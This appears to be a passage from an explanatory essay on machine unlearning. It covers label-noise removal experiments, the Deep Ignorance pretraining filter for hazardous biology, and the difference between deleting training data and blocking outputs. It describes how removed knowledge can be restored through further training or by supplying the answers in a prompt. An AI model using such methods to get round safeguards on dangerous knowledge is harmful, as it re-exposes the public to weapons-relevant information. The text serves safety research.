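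Santana and Cordeiro report that removing images that belong to none of the classes can instead lower accuracy. They mixed CIFAR-100 images into CIFAR-10 under random labels, then retrained without them. Removing these images lowered accuracy from 95.11% to 93.77% when they made up 30% of the data, and to 90.98% when they made up 60%. When another 30% of the data was ordinary images with wrong labels, alongside 30% from CIFAR-100, removing both groups lowered accuracy from 89.34% to 75.64%. Santana and Cordeiro suggest that the CIFAR-100 images still helped the network learn useful features.

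These figures are hard to reconcile with the described design. If the foreign pictures replaced CIFAR-10 images, the original network had far fewer correct images to learn from at 60% than at 30%, yet it scored 95.11% both times. Retraining should have used 20,000 correctly labelled images in each of the last two tests, but the results differ by 15 points. A network can plausibly still learn useful features from a badly labelled image, and a developer could test this by correcting the labels instead of deleting the images. The size of the effect remains uncertain.

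### Dangerous knowledge

If the aim is to keep a model from knowing a subject, deleting one document rarely makes sense, because others contain the same facts. The natural forget set is the whole topic, which is easiest to remove before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone build a weapon.

They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strong filter removed every training document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. They then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter.

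The filtered models performed at about chance on WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, when the researchers scored each possible answer separately. They also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much training as models protected by methods applied after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities, which they tested with questions on 53 non-biological subjects and with measures of common sense and reading comprehension.

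This is good evidence against the general claim that large deletions break models. The filter was also imprecise. A weaker version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a trained classifier, which removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. Based on the classifier's labels, nearly half of what the strong filter had removed from that stage was harmless text that merely used the same vocabulary. Those documents are like ordinary neighbours in an image search, and removing them did no visible harm outside biology.

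The keyword filter did much less damage than D'Angelo and colleagues' nearest-neighbour rule did to their image classifiers. It removed less than a tenth of the training data, while their rule removed about three quarters, and most of the loss was in the subject the researchers wanted to remove. General abilities such as reading comprehension draw on the entire collection, so plenty of the data that supports them remained.

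The test has limits. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on the same 550 billion tokens, repeating a little of the filtered data where needed, so they measured the effect of losing a topic, not of having less training. Their finding of no loss applies only to abilities unrelated to biology, and a medical student might notice more damage than the general tests showed. Leading models are also much larger than the ones tested and may be better at working out missing facts from what remains.

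That last problem would be worse for subjects that can be worked out from basic knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* points out that a capable chemist can derive the formulas of some toxic molecules from a school curriculum. Removing all school chemistry to prevent this would be absurd. Topic filtering is most promising where the dangerous knowledge consists of specialised facts that general texts seldom contain.

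### Removing data and controlling outputs

All these cases involve a distinction that *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* draws between removing data from training and preventing certain outputs. Achieving one does not achieve the other. If a company deletes every document that contains a phone number, a model that has learned how phone numbers look can still produce that number. A filter can also stop the number from appearing while the model's parameters still encode it.

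The distinction affects what a company should do about a request. If the woman objects that the company used her photograph without consent, removing her pictures from the training data answers the complaint, even if the model can still generate pictures of her. If she objects to the model generating pictures of her, the company needs to block them. In a 2019 ruling on the right to be forgotten, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain results from searches in EU countries, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

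Neither tool gives complete protection. A filter that blocks pictures of the woman needs some record of what she looks like, so the company may have to keep the data she wanted erased. Filters also do little when a developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone can then run the model without one. No change to a model controls what people do with harmless-looking answers.

Later work gives reason to accept the distinction but not all of the paper's pessimism. The paper shows that removal cannot guarantee what a model will output, but a method without guarantees can still work well, as Liu and colleagues' strictest text filter did. O'Brien and colleagues used a list of keywords to draw a crude boundary around a subject, and it was good enough for their tests, although the paper expresses doubt that anyone can draw a reasonable boundary around a subject such as synthetic biology.

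In another of their experiments, the filtered models answered the biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as the paper's argument predicts. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal representation of harmful text, prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood further training combined with such passages. A company that keeps its model's weights private could use this weakness by giving vetted researchers access to a database of the missing knowledge and withholding it from everyone else.

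Triantafillou and colleagues' definition of "unlearning" is a more constructive response to vague goals because it uses a specific reference, a model that never trained on the concept. Such models are usually too expensive to build, but O'Brien and colleagues have published filtered models that come close for hazardous biology. Other researchers can now compare an approximately unlearned model with one that hardly encountered the subject.
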